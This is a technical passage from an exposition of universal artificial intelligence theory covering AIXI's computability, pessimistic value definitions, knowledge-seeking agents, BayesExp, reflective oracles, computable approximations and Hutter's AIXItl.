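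In the agent's case, the worst compatible distribution assigns the probability lost after a history to the continuation with the lowest utility. If the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative, this continuation gives reward 0 forever, which has the same value as termination. The Choquet integral of the discounted rewards then equals the recursive value V. Using V therefore does not require interpreting the lost probability as termination, since an agent that interpreted it as ignorance and assumed the worst would calculate the same value.

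If 0 is not a possible reward, the readings differ. Wyeth and Hutter describe a perilous environment with two actions, 1 and 2. The reward equals the number of the action, but each time the agent takes action 2, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before giving the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t).

An agent that always takes action 1 has a value of 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 2^(−t). On the termination reading, its value is

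2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow a gap is reward 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. The agent is thus certain of a total of 1, and each reward of 2 adds a further 1 · 2^(−t) with probability 2^(−t):

1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3.

The table also shows two other treatments of the same environment. Under W, the risky policy has value zero because the agent almost certainly dies eventually. Solomonoff's normalisation removes the danger entirely.

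| Treatment of lost probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only endless histories count (W) | 1 | 0 |
| Termination (V) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The safe policy is better on the first two treatments and the risky policy on the last two. The worst-case result also depends on which rewards count as possible. Adding 0 to the possible rewards lowers the risky policy's value back to 2/3, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

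Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify expecting the worst, and they suggest looking for a well-founded method of normalisation instead. Wyeth's post introducing the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, is somewhat more favourable to pessimism. It treats the result as one piece of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance.

### Values for any utility function

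Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which does not require rewards, to define a version of AIXI that can pursue any continuous utility function on histories. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of an endless history determines its utility to any desired precision, as with a discounted sum of rewards. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an undiscounted agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

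The worst-case value has a useful computability property. Let g(h) be the utility that a history h already guarantees, which is the lowest utility of any endless continuation of h. As a history h grows into a longer history h′, the guarantee can only rise. The worst-case value of a policy π is

g(start) + Σ ν^π(h′) · [g(h′) − g(h)].

The sum runs over all histories h′ with at least one step, and h is h′ without its last step. ν^π(h′) is the probability of h′ under the policy. If the lowest possible reward is 0, each increase is γₜrₜ, and the formula gives V at the start.

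Since no increase is negative, raising the estimate of any probability never lowers the total. A program that can calculate the guarantees and approximate the probabilities from below can therefore approximate the value from below too. Wyeth and Hutter prove a more general version, in which the utility need only be lower semicomputable, continuous and non-negative. The optimal value is then lower semicomputable for every lower semicomputable environment, because a program can examine one policy after another and keep the highest value found so far.

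This property does not hold for negative rewards on the termination reading. If an ending counts as 0 and the next reward is −1, a higher probability of receiving another percept lowers the value. In the coin-tossing program with reward −1 for each percept, the estimates fall from −1/2 to −5/8 and −21/32 on their way to −2/3. The value is then upper semicomputable but generally not lower semicomputable. If rewards of both signs can occur, the estimates can move in either direction. The value at the start is still limit computable, because discounting limits the effect of all later rewards.

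The ignorance reading avoids the problem when rewards are bounded. Adding a constant to every reward also raises the worst case after a gap, so the values of all policies change by the same amount and the agent's preferences stay the same. A program can therefore shift the rewards until none are negative, approximate the value from below, and shift the result back. The agent also has no reason to seek gaps, since it expects the worst possible continuation after them.

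Conditioning on a history can also break the property, and shifting does not restore it. Computing the value after a history requires dividing by the history's probability, so the value is in general only limit computable, like the conditional probabilities of ξ.

Even when the value is lower semicomputable, ε-optimal AIXI stays at the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy. To reject an action safely, an agent needs an upper bound on that action's value, but lower semicomputability gives only lower bounds. The environment in which ε-optimal AIXI solves the halting problem has a lower semicomputable value at the start. Wyeth and Hutter note that lower semicomputability can still help prove that AIXItl converges.

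## Where do other universal agents sit?

AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to bring more reward. It may therefore never try the actions that would correct its mistakes, and Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Other universal agents change one part of AIXI. Knowledge-seeking agents pursue information instead of reward. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. Reflective agents keep AIXI's goal but use different hypotheses, under which the environment may contain other agents of the same kind. The general upper bounds are:

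| Agent | Exact | Almost optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Knowledge-seeking, finite horizon | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Knowledge-seeking, infinite discounted horizon | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |
| BayesExp | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Reflective version of AIXI, with a suitable oracle | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₂ |

### Agents that seek entropy or information

Entropy measures how surprising an uncertain outcome will be on average. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The entropy-seeking agent, which Orseau introduced in 2011, looks for unpredictable percepts. The value of a policy up to a horizon m is the entropy of the percepts it will produce:

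V_Ent(h) = E[−log₂ ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h)].

The information-seeking agent, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed in 2013, looks for percepts that will change its beliefs:

V_IG(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ | h) · log₂ [ν(eₜ…eₘ | h) / ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h)].

Here w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν after history h. The inner sum runs over the possible percepts and is large when ν's predictions differ greatly from the mixture's. The whole expression is the amount by which the agent expects the entropy of its weights to fall.

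Suppose there are two possible environments, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Action α shows the agent a fair coin toss in both. Action β shows a lamp that is on in one environment and off in the other. The coin toss has 1 bit of entropy but reveals nothing about which environment the agent is in. The lamp has 0.47 bits of entropy, all of which is information about the environment. The entropy-seeking agent keeps watching the coin, while the information-seeking agent looks at the lamp. If every environment in the class is deterministic, the two objectives coincide.

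Gaps in the mixture can also mislead an entropy-seeking agent. Leike and Hutter describe two equally likely environments that stop with probability 0.9 after α and 0.5 after β. If they continue, one sends the percept 0 after α and the other sends 1, while both send 0 after β. Only α can distinguish them, but the formula gives it a value of 0.43 bits, against 0.5 for β, because it counts the chance of stopping as surprise. Leike and Hutter therefore use Solomonoff's normalisation of ξ, which raises α to 1 bit and lowers β to 0. This doesn't raise the level of incomputability, since the normalised probabilities are still limit computable.

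With a finite horizon, both values are limit computable. V_Ent combines finitely many probabilities by sums, products and logarithms, and the arithmetic rule for Δ⁰₂ functions extends to logarithms of positive functions. V_IG also sums over infinitely many environments, which Leike and Hutter do not discuss in their short proof. The result still holds because each environment contributes at most a constant times its prior weight. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate how much weight remains after the first N environments, so it can find an N beyond which the rest have a negligible effect on the sum.

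The theorems used for AIXI then imply that some exactly optimal policy is Δ⁰₃. They also imply that some ε-optimal policy is limit computable, provided that the agent divides its tolerance among the remaining steps.

### Can exact knowledge-seekers lie lower?

Leike and Hutter prove no lower bounds for knowledge-seeking agents, but they expect that the Δ⁰₃ upper bound cannot be improved. The mirroring method from the section on exact AIXI confirms this for an entropy-seeking agent that looks only one step ahead, for at least one universal mixture.

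Suppose the only percepts are 0 and 1. As before, an environment ν first sends the agent a number n, coded as n ones followed by a zero. If the agent takes β, the next percept is 1. If it takes α, ν runs program n on a hidden input that it draws, and sends a 1 only if the program halts. Mix ν with four copies of ξ. For this one step, one copy swaps the two actions, one swaps the two percepts, one swaps both, and one swaps neither. Together, the copies give both percepts the same probability after either action.

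Let b be the total probability that the copies assign to the next percept, c the share that comes from ν, and s the probability that program n halts on the hidden input. After normalisation, the probability of a 1 following α is

(b/2 + c · s) / (b + c · s).

For β, the formula is the same with s = 1. Its value is never below 1/2 and rises with s, so the entropy falls as s rises. If b = c, β has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and α has 0.92 bits when s = 1/2. Action α is therefore better unless n halts on every input, in which case the two actions tie. An agent that favours β in ties takes β exactly when n halts on every input, so its policy is Π⁰₂-hard and not limit computable. As with AIXI, the result holds however the agent breaks ties if the proof uses two sets that no Δ⁰₂ set separates.

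This does not settle the question for information-seeking agents, whose value also depends on how each environment's predictions differ from those of the mixture.

### Why an infinite horizon may cost another level

Over an infinite horizon, the total entropy or information may be infinite, so the agent has to discount it. Leike points out that the proof for the reward-seeking value V then no longer works, because it relies on V never falling as the horizon grows, and entropy may fall. If the probability of one of two percepts rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.47 to 0.08. Entropy falls this way when the agent learns a deterministic environment, since the probability of the correct percept converges to 1. Information gain can be negative, because new evidence may leave the agent less certain.

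The definition therefore needs another quantifier, just as the definition of the iterative value W does. Without further assumptions, Leike shows only that the optimal value is Δ⁰₃, which leads to Δ⁰₄ for exactly optimal policies and Δ⁰₃ for ε-optimal ones.

This problem doesn't arise if the discount weights multiply the expected entropy of each percept separately. If there are 16 possible percepts, each has an entropy of at most 4 bits, so all steps after m together add at most 4 · Γₘ₊₁ bits. A machine with a halting oracle can choose a horizon that makes this remainder as small as necessary, and the value is limit computable again. The same bound applies to information, because a percept's expected information about the environment never exceeds its entropy.

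### BayesExp

BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI. It uses a sequence of thresholds ε₁, ε₂, … that fall to 0. At each decision, it checks how much information it could gain within the εₜ-effective horizon, written Hₜ(εₜ):

- If the optimal information-seeking value is above εₜ, BayesExp follows an optimal information-seeking policy for Hₜ(εₜ) steps.
- Otherwise, it takes one action that is optimal for reward under ξ, and then checks again.

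BayesExp is Δ⁰₃ because both of the policies it uses are. Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable but leave the question open. They do construct a limit-computable version by replacing the exact policies with almost optimal ones. The reward-seeking policy is 2^(−t)-optimal at step t, and the information-seeking policy is εₜ/2-optimal.

Their theorem concerns weak asymptotic optimality, which requires the average shortfall in value to vanish:

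(1/t) · Σ [V_opt(hₖ) − V^π(hₖ)] → 0 as t → ∞,

where k runs from 1 to t and hₖ is the history before step k. This must happen with probability 1 in every environment of the class. The standard allows the agent to keep exploring as long as it does so ever more rarely. The theorem states that if a computable, non-increasing sequence of positive numbers εₜ satisfies

εₜ → 0 and Hₜ(εₜ)/(t · εₜ) → 0,

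then some limit-computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments.

A rough count shows why the condition has this form. Suppose the agent can gain at most C bits of information in total. Each exploration phase up to step t yields at least about εₜ/2 bits on average, so there are at most about 2C/εₜ phases. If each lasts at most Hₜ(εₜ) steps, exploration takes up at most a fraction 2C · Hₜ(εₜ)/(t · εₜ) of the first t steps, which goes to 0 under the condition. In the remaining steps, the agent has little left to learn, so acting well under ξ also means acting well in the true environment.

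Geometric discounting meets the condition. With a discount factor of 0.9 and εₜ = 1/√t, the effective horizon is 44 steps at t = 10,000 and 66 steps at t = 1,000,000, and the ratio in the condition falls from 0.44 to 0.066. With weights 1/t², the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so the condition fails. No policy is weakly asymptotically optimal with these weights, because Lattimore proved that this requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age.

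The limit-computable version must also round the information-seeking value to a grid, as ε-optimal AIXI does with its values. Otherwise, the agent might never settle on whether to explore when the value equals εₜ exactly. With rounding, it may explore when the value is slightly below εₜ or exploit when the value is slightly above, but this changes only the constants in the argument.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

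BayesExp still assumes that the true environment is computable. This assumption fails if the environment contains another agent like AIXI. For example, an environment might show the agent each action of a second agent, which runs AIXI. If this environment were lower semicomputable, AIXI's policy would be too, and AIXI would then be computable, because every lower semicomputable deterministic policy is computable. AIXI is not computable, so the environment is not among the hypotheses in ξ, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also notes, and the guarantee that the agent's predictions converge to the truth does not apply.

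More powerful hypotheses of the usual kind do not help, for the same reason that mixing limit-computable measures does not give a limit-computable mixture. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) states that if the hypotheses may call a deterministic oracle, the predictions of the best mixture are not computable with that oracle.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015. Their reflective oracle answers questions about the output of probabilistic machines, which are programs that can toss coins. These machines may themselves call the oracle. A query consists of a machine T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define the permitted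 answers as follows:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.
- Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

The random answers prevent contradictions. Let T be a machine that asks the oracle whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of its answer. If the oracle always answers 1, T always outputs 0, so the answer should have been 0. If the oracle always answers 0, T always outputs 1, so the answer should have been 1. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so neither of the first two rules applies and the random answer is permitted. Answering 1 with any other probability would break a rule.

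The oracle also redistributes the probability that a machine never halts among its outputs. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5, and may answer either way in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a single cutoff, say 0.4, with the answer always 1 below it and always 0 above it. A machine can find this cutoff to any precision by binary search, and then output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The oracle turns every semimeasure into a measure this way. Since no environment in the resulting class ever stops, the recursive value V and the iterative value W agree.

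### A Bayesian agent inside its own class

With such an oracle, the mixture of all hypotheses is itself a hypothesis. The obstacle for AIXI's mixture is the denominator of its conditional probabilities. Leike and colleagues take this denominator from the mixture's completed predictions for the shorter history, which can be estimated to any precision using the oracle. The quotient can then be approximated from below, and the oracle completes the resulting predictions. This isn't circular, because each prediction depends only on earlier ones.

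An optimal policy also belongs to the class. For two actions α and β, the agent builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(V(hα) − V(hβ) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer as it likes, but then either action is optimal. Ties, which raise the level of exact AIXI, therefore cost this agent nothing. Its policy may be random, however. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but Leike and colleagues note that the oracle is typically not enough to compute them.

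### How incomputable is a reflective oracle?

The original existence proof used a fixed-point theorem and gave no way to construct a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their program searches through partial oracles, which at stage k assign probabilities to the answers for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). The program tests a partial oracle by running the machines in those queries for k steps and checking whether their outputs so far violate the rules. If the partial oracle passes, the program tries to extend it to stage k + 1, changing each existing probability by at most 2^(−(k+1)). If no extension passes, the program backtracks.

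Since a reflective oracle exists, rounding its answers gives a partial oracle that passes at every stage, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the program revises each choice only finitely often. The probabilities converge to those of a reflective oracle, but the program can never determine whether it will backtrack again.

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any desired precision. If one could, a machine could run it on the query about itself and then output the opposite with certainty, instead of at random. No machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle either. If one could, it could then compute the limit-computable oracle's answers, leading to the same contradiction.

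Wyeth and colleagues point out that some reflective oracles are not even limit computable. If a machine runs forever on every input, the rules do not constrain an oracle's answers about its output, so those answers can encode any sequence. How incomputable a reflective agent is therefore depends on its oracle. With the limit-computable oracle, the agent's action probabilities are limit computable, even though the agent is exactly optimal for its mixture. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. Almost optimal AIXI is also limit computable, but it is not in its own hypothesis class.

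The two agents also consider different hypotheses. The reflective class contains every environment that never stops and whose probabilities a program can estimate to any precision. With the limit-computable oracle, every environment in the class has limit-computable conditional probabilities. Leike and colleagues start from machines that output the next percept directly, so that a program without an oracle could approximate the conditional probabilities from below. AIXI only requires that the probabilities of whole sequences can be approximated this way, which allows more environments. The proof that the search succeeds depends on the stricter requirement.

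Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction from binary outputs to any finite set of actions and percepts, and use it to find the level of two further agents:

- Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to the current weights, follows an optimal policy for it over an effective horizon, and then draws again. It is limit computable with a suitable oracle if a program can estimate the prior weights and they add up to 1. AIXI's usual weights do not meet this condition, so a draw might never produce an environment.
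- Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of planning them, and chooses only the next action. For its predictions to be reliable, its own policy must be among those it considers. The reflective class provides this, and a suitable oracle makes the policy limit computable.

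## What does limit computability give in practice?

Since ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, a program's guesses at its next action converge. Let a(h, k) be the program's guess after history h and k steps of computation, and let π(h) be the guess on which it eventually settles. If we stop the program after the same number of steps at every decision, say k = 10¹², we have an ordinary computable agent. For any given history h, this agent chooses π(h) if k is large enough. A single k also works for any finite set of histories, because we can take the largest number of steps required for any of them, but nobody can calculate this number in general.

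### No rule for when to stop

No computable rule K gives a sufficient number of steps K(h) for every history h. If one did, a program could calculate K(h), run the approximation for that many steps and output a(h, K(h)). That program would be a computable ε-optimal policy, but AIXI has no such policy for any ε below 1, whatever the reference machine, by the episode argument in the section on almost optimal agents.

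The rule could also depend on the guesses themselves. For example, an agent might act once its current guess has lasted as many steps as the agent took to reach it, so a guess reached at step 1,000 would have to last until step 2,000. Since the guesses converge, this agent always acts eventually. But its rule is computable, so it must stop too early after some histories.

Every computable rule stops at the wrong action after infinitely many histories. If a rule did so after only finitely many, a program could store the right actions for those histories in a table and follow the rule everywhere else, which would make π computable.

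### A choice that depends on a halting program

A toy example shows what an agent can lose by stopping too early. There are two possible environments, and the agent's first action determines all later rewards. In environment A, action α leads to reward 1 forever and β to reward 0 forever. In environment B, it is the other way round. The weights come from three programs:

- a 2-bit program for A, with weight 1/4
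- a 3-bit program for B, with weight 1/8
- a 2-bit program for B, with weight 1/4, which first runs another program p and produces percepts only if p halts.

If p halts at step N, the third program starts to count towards B, and the better action changes:

| Steps of computation | Weight of A | Weight of B | Value of α | Value of β | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than N | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | α |
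| N or more | 1/4 | 3/8 | 2/5 | 3/5 | β |

If p never halts, the first row applies forever and α is the right action. Until step N, the agent cannot distinguish the two cases by running p.

If the agent has a deadline of T steps and p halts after it, the agent takes α, which is worth 2/5, although β is worth 3/5. It loses 1/5, so it is not ε-optimal for any ε up to 1/5. Always taking β doesn't solve this, because it loses 1/3 if p never halts. If the agent could assign a probability q to p halting after the deadline, it could compare the expected losses, q/5 for α and (1 − q)/3 for β, and take β only if q were above 5/8. But the approximation provides only a current guess, not a probability.

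More computation can also make the choice worse. Suppose a fourth program, a 2-bit one for A, waits for a different program to halt at a later step N′. From then on, A has weight 1/2 and α is worth 4/7, so α is the right action after all. An agent chooses correctly if its deadline is before N or after N′, but wrongly if its deadline is between them.

The loss is large because the agent cannot reverse its mistake. If it could choose again at every step, it could identify the environment from its first reward, since A and B always give different rewards for the same action. With geometric discounting at g = 0.99, the first reward makes up only 1% of the value, so the loss in the original example would fall from 0.2 to 0.002. Experience can therefore make up for missing computation, but only where early mistakes do little lasting damage.

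### A table of AIXI's first moves

If we measure value only at the start, computable policies can come as close to AIXI as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for every policy π and every δ > 0, there is a computable policy π′ with

|V^π′_ξ(start) − V^π_ξ(start)| < δ.

A policy's starting value under ξ is also called its Legg-Hutter intelligence, after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence for its own reference machine.

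The proof is short. Choose m large enough that the discount weights after step m make up less than δ of the total:

Γₘ₊₁/Γ₁ < δ.

The policy π′ follows a table of π's first m moves, with an entry for each history that may occur, and then takes the same arbitrary action forever. The table is finite, so π′ is computable. The two policies have the same expected rewards in the first m steps, and later rewards can change the value by less than δ. Leike extends the result to policies that choose actions at random by storing rounded probabilities instead of actions.

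For g = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, 44 moves are enough. With two actions and two percepts, the table needs an entry for every sequence of at most 43 percepts, since the policy determines the actions. The table therefore has 2⁴⁴ − 1 entries, or about 17.6 trillion. At one bit each, they take up 2.2 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

The main obstacle is finding the right table, not storing it, because the theorem shows only that a suitable one exists. Any finite table is computable, even one that lists which of the first million programs halt, because some program has the right entries built in. To fill in AIXI's table, we would have to compare the values of its actions, and a program can only approximate these values, with no way to determine how close the approximations are.

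For some reference machines, we can prove that no program is able to produce such a table for every δ. Take the machine for which every 1/9-optimal policy solves the halting problem. After observations of n ones and a zero, the agent should take β if program n halts and α otherwise, and the wrong choice lowers the value by at least 1/5. Suppose that a program could produce a suitable table for any δ. We could then find out whether program n halts:

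1. Pick a sequence of percepts with these observations. Search for a number c > 0 such that the sequence has probability at least c whatever the agent does. The search succeeds because the mixture gives every finite sequence a positive probability.
2. Let t be the step of the choice. Seen from the start, a wrong choice costs at least c · (Γₜ/Γ₁) · 1/5. Request a table for a δ smaller than this.
3. Look up what the resulting policy does after the sequence. It cannot afford the wrong choice, so its action reveals whether program n halts.

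An approximation of AIXI can stop after k steps of computation and take the action with the highest estimated value. As k grows, its value at the start converges to AIXI's, because only finitely many histories matter in the first m steps and the loss from its choice after each of them goes to 0. This holds even if a tie keeps its choice switching between two actions however large k gets. Leike argues that limiting the resources of this approximation is a simpler way to make AIXI computable than AIXItl, the agent Hutter designed for the purpose, and that AIXItl does not converge to AIXI.

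None of this helps an agent at later time steps. After its last stored move, the agent with the table repeats a single action, however bad the results.

### Do computable approximations agree?

Two common objections to Solomonoff's prior are that it depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine and that it is incomputable. The usual answer to the first is that the choice matters less as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter note that when the prior predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. The usual answer to the second is that computable approximations exist. For example, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) calls the prior uncomputable but says computable functions can approximate it increasingly well.

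Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2023) that the two answers are in tension. The exact priors converge with more data, but computable approximations to them do not always converge. Someone who relies on an approximation to answer the second objection therefore loses the answer to the first.

Putnam's construction provides a simple example. Let p be a computable approximation to a prior M, which we get by stopping the approximation of M's predictions according to some computable rule. Let z be the sequence whose next symbol is always one to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. Since p is computable, z is too. Now let D be the measure that gives probability 1 to z, and define

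M′ = ½M + ½D and p′ = ½p + ½D.

M′ is a Solomonoff prior for a different reference machine, and p′ approximates M′ just as p approximates M. On the sequence z, they make these predictions:

| Predictor | Computable? | Probability of the correct next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| M | no | converges to 1 |
| M′ | no | converges to 1 |
| p | yes | never above 1/2 |
| p′ | yes | converges to 1 |

After ten symbols, p′ gives the correct next symbol a probability above 0.999. The approximations disagree more and more, even though the two exact priors come to agree. We can also compare p and p′ by logarithmic loss, which Sterkenburg uses to measure how well predictors do. When a symbol occurs that a predictor gave probability q, the predictor's loss grows by −log₂ q bits. After t symbols of z, p has a loss of at least t bits, while p′ has a loss of at most 1 bit.

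Sterkenburg notes that for any two exact Solomonoff priors, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. These sequences cannot be computable, since all Solomonoff priors learn every computable sequence. The approximations may fail to agree even on a computable sequence.

An approximation is of limited use for estimating probabilities without some bound on its error, even if, as a defender might reply, it is only a tool and the exact prior remains the standard. On z, M's probability for the correct symbol approaches 1 while p's never exceeds 1/2, so the error eventually exceeds 0.49. Since p could follow any computable stopping rule, none can keep the error below 0.49 on all sequences.

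Another possible reply is to restrict the hypotheses. Suppose two people mix the same computable list of computable measures, but with different positive weights. Both mixtures are computable if the weights are, and both converge to the truth for every source on the list. This preserves both agreement and computability, but only for a narrower class of sources. Each mixture still fails to learn some computable sequence.

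### From prediction to action

For agents, the answer to the first objection fails even without approximation. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Pick any computable policy π, and let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever once it departs. For a small ε, the mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is universal. While the agent follows π, the two parts predict the same percepts, so experience never changes their relative weights. After normalisation, ν always has weight 1/(1 + ε), and departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). Exact AIXI for ξ′ therefore follows π for as long as the value of π under ξ stays above ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, departing is worth at most 0.091, so the agent will not try anything else if it expects 0.1 or more from carrying on.

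Predictors watching the same sequence all receive the same data, but agents in the same environment may act differently and therefore receive different data. One of them may then never see the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task in which the agent receives reward 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. This cannot happen if AIXI looks only one step ahead, because it then ignores later punishment.

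A dogmatic prior can also make it easy to come close to AIXI's value. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and any δ > 0, there is a universal mixture under which the policy's value at the start is within δ of the maximum. Getting this close doesn't require filling in a table of AIXI's moves, but the agent's high score has little to do with its ability.

Agents that keep exploring depend less on the reference machine. If the discount function meets the condition given earlier, BayesExp's average shortfall in value goes to 0 in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior. Two versions of BayesExp with different machines will therefore both act almost optimally most of the time. They may still earn very different rewards, because one may fall into a trap that the other avoids.

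Neth's point about approximations carries over to these agents. For any computable deterministic policy π, consider an environment that gives reward 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one π would take, and reward 0 otherwise. This environment is computable, and π earns nothing in it, although an agent that knew the environment could earn 1 at every step. With geometric discounting, the limit-computable version of BayesExp learns to do well there. But if we stop its computations by a computable rule, it becomes a computable policy, and it earns nothing in the environment constructed in the same way against that policy.

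## What does AIXItl compute, and what does it guarantee?

If we stop an approximation of AIXI after a trillion steps, nothing guarantees that it acts better than other programs that use a trillion steps. AIXItl is Hutter's attempt to provide such a guarantee. It is a computable agent that considers programs of up to l bits, runs each for at most t steps per cycle, and follows the one with the highest proved value. Hutter first described it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007).

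### Limiting the agent instead of the environments

A more obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula but mix only environments whose programs have at most l bits and need at most t steps. Hutter considers this option first. With A possible actions, E possible percepts and a planning horizon of h steps, such an agent needs about

Aʰ · Eʰ · 2ˡ · t

steps per cycle. This is 2ˡ times as long as a brute-force planner would take if it already knew the environment. Hutter rejects the design because brute-force planning is such a poor standard. In chess, the agent would be sure to match only programs that search every line of play, and these play badly if they have to move in a reasonable time.

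AIXItl instead limits the agent's own programs, so a chess program that uses clever shortcuts is one of the candidates. It doesn't limit the environments, since it still evaluates every candidate by its value under the full mixture ξ.

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes AIXItl as limiting the environments, a description that better fits the rejected design. The paper proposes UCAI, a family of agents with no fixed limits on length or time. UCAI's environment models can come from any system in which every program terminates, such as a typed lambda calculus. This gives UCAI more environments than the rejected design, but not more than ξ.

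### Programs that rate themselves

No program can compute how much reward each candidate would bring under ξ, so AIXItl cannot use that quantity to choose between them. Hutter instead requires each candidate program p to output a number wₖ along with its action at every cycle k. This number is meant to be a lower bound on the value of following p from then on.

If any claim were allowed, a useless program could win by outputting a huge number. The verification condition, written VA(p) for "valid approximation", prevents this:

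wₖ ≤ V^p_ξ(h) for every cycle k and every history h up to that cycle.

AIXItl uses only programs for which it finds a proof of VA(p) in a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The values these programs claim may be too low but never too high. A program that always claims 0 is valid because rewards are never negative, but AIXItl selects it only if no other valid program it has found claims more.

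The condition covers histories that p would never produce itself, which matters because other programs may have chosen the earlier actions. Each candidate therefore receives the agent's actual actions and percepts as input and has to continue from there.

In this condition, Hutter does not divide by the probability of the history, but this does not affect the ranking. The undivided value is lower semicomputable, so if a number is less than this value, a finite computation can confirm that, and the computation can be written as a proof in a formal system like PA.

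### The algorithm

AIXItl has three parameters: the program length l, the time t per cycle and the maximum proof length n. It works as follows:

1. Go through all strings of up to n bits and check whether each is a proof of VA(p) for some program p. Keep every program that has such a proof.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. At each cycle, give every remaining program the latest action and percept, and run it for up to t steps. If it does not finish in time, set its claim to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
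4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

The agent carries out the first two steps only once. The programs keep their memory between cycles, so they can build on earlier calculations. The agent has to run all of them in every cycle, because a program it has never selected may later have the highest claimed value.

Suppose that three programs remain, with these claims and true values at some cycle:

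| Program | Claim | True value |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| p₂ | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| p₃ | 0.20 | 0.20 |

AIXItl follows p₂. The best program is p₁, but it can justify only a claim of 0.30.

### What is AIXItl at least as good as?

Hutter's optimality theorem uses an ordering based on claims. A program p is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′ if, after every history, p's claim is at least as high as that of p′. By this ordering, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as every program that

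- has at most l bits,
- needs at most t steps per cycle, and
- has a proof of VA(p) of at most n bits.

The theorem follows from the algorithm because every such program is among the candidates and AIXItl always adopts the highest claim. In the example, AIXItl therefore ranks above p₁ even though p₁ would earn more.

Hutter says the result shows, roughly, that if AI problems have a computable solution, AIXItl is one. But *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also lists exceptions. A program may act well but be unable to justify its actions in the available time. VA(p) may be true but have no proof, or only a very long one. A program may also be bad at continuing another program's strategy, as when a chess player takes over someone else's game.

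This last problem can make AIXItl earn less than the claim it adopts. Suppose the agent acts for two steps, without discounting:

- Program p takes α twice, which brings a reward of 0.9 at the second step. It claims 0.9 at first. At the second step it runs out of time to justify a claim, so it claims 0.
- Program p′ always takes β, which brings 0.1 at the second step. It claims 0.1 both times.

Both programs satisfy the verification condition. AIXItl follows p at the first step and p′ at the second, and earns 0.1. If it had stayed with p, it would have earned 0.9.

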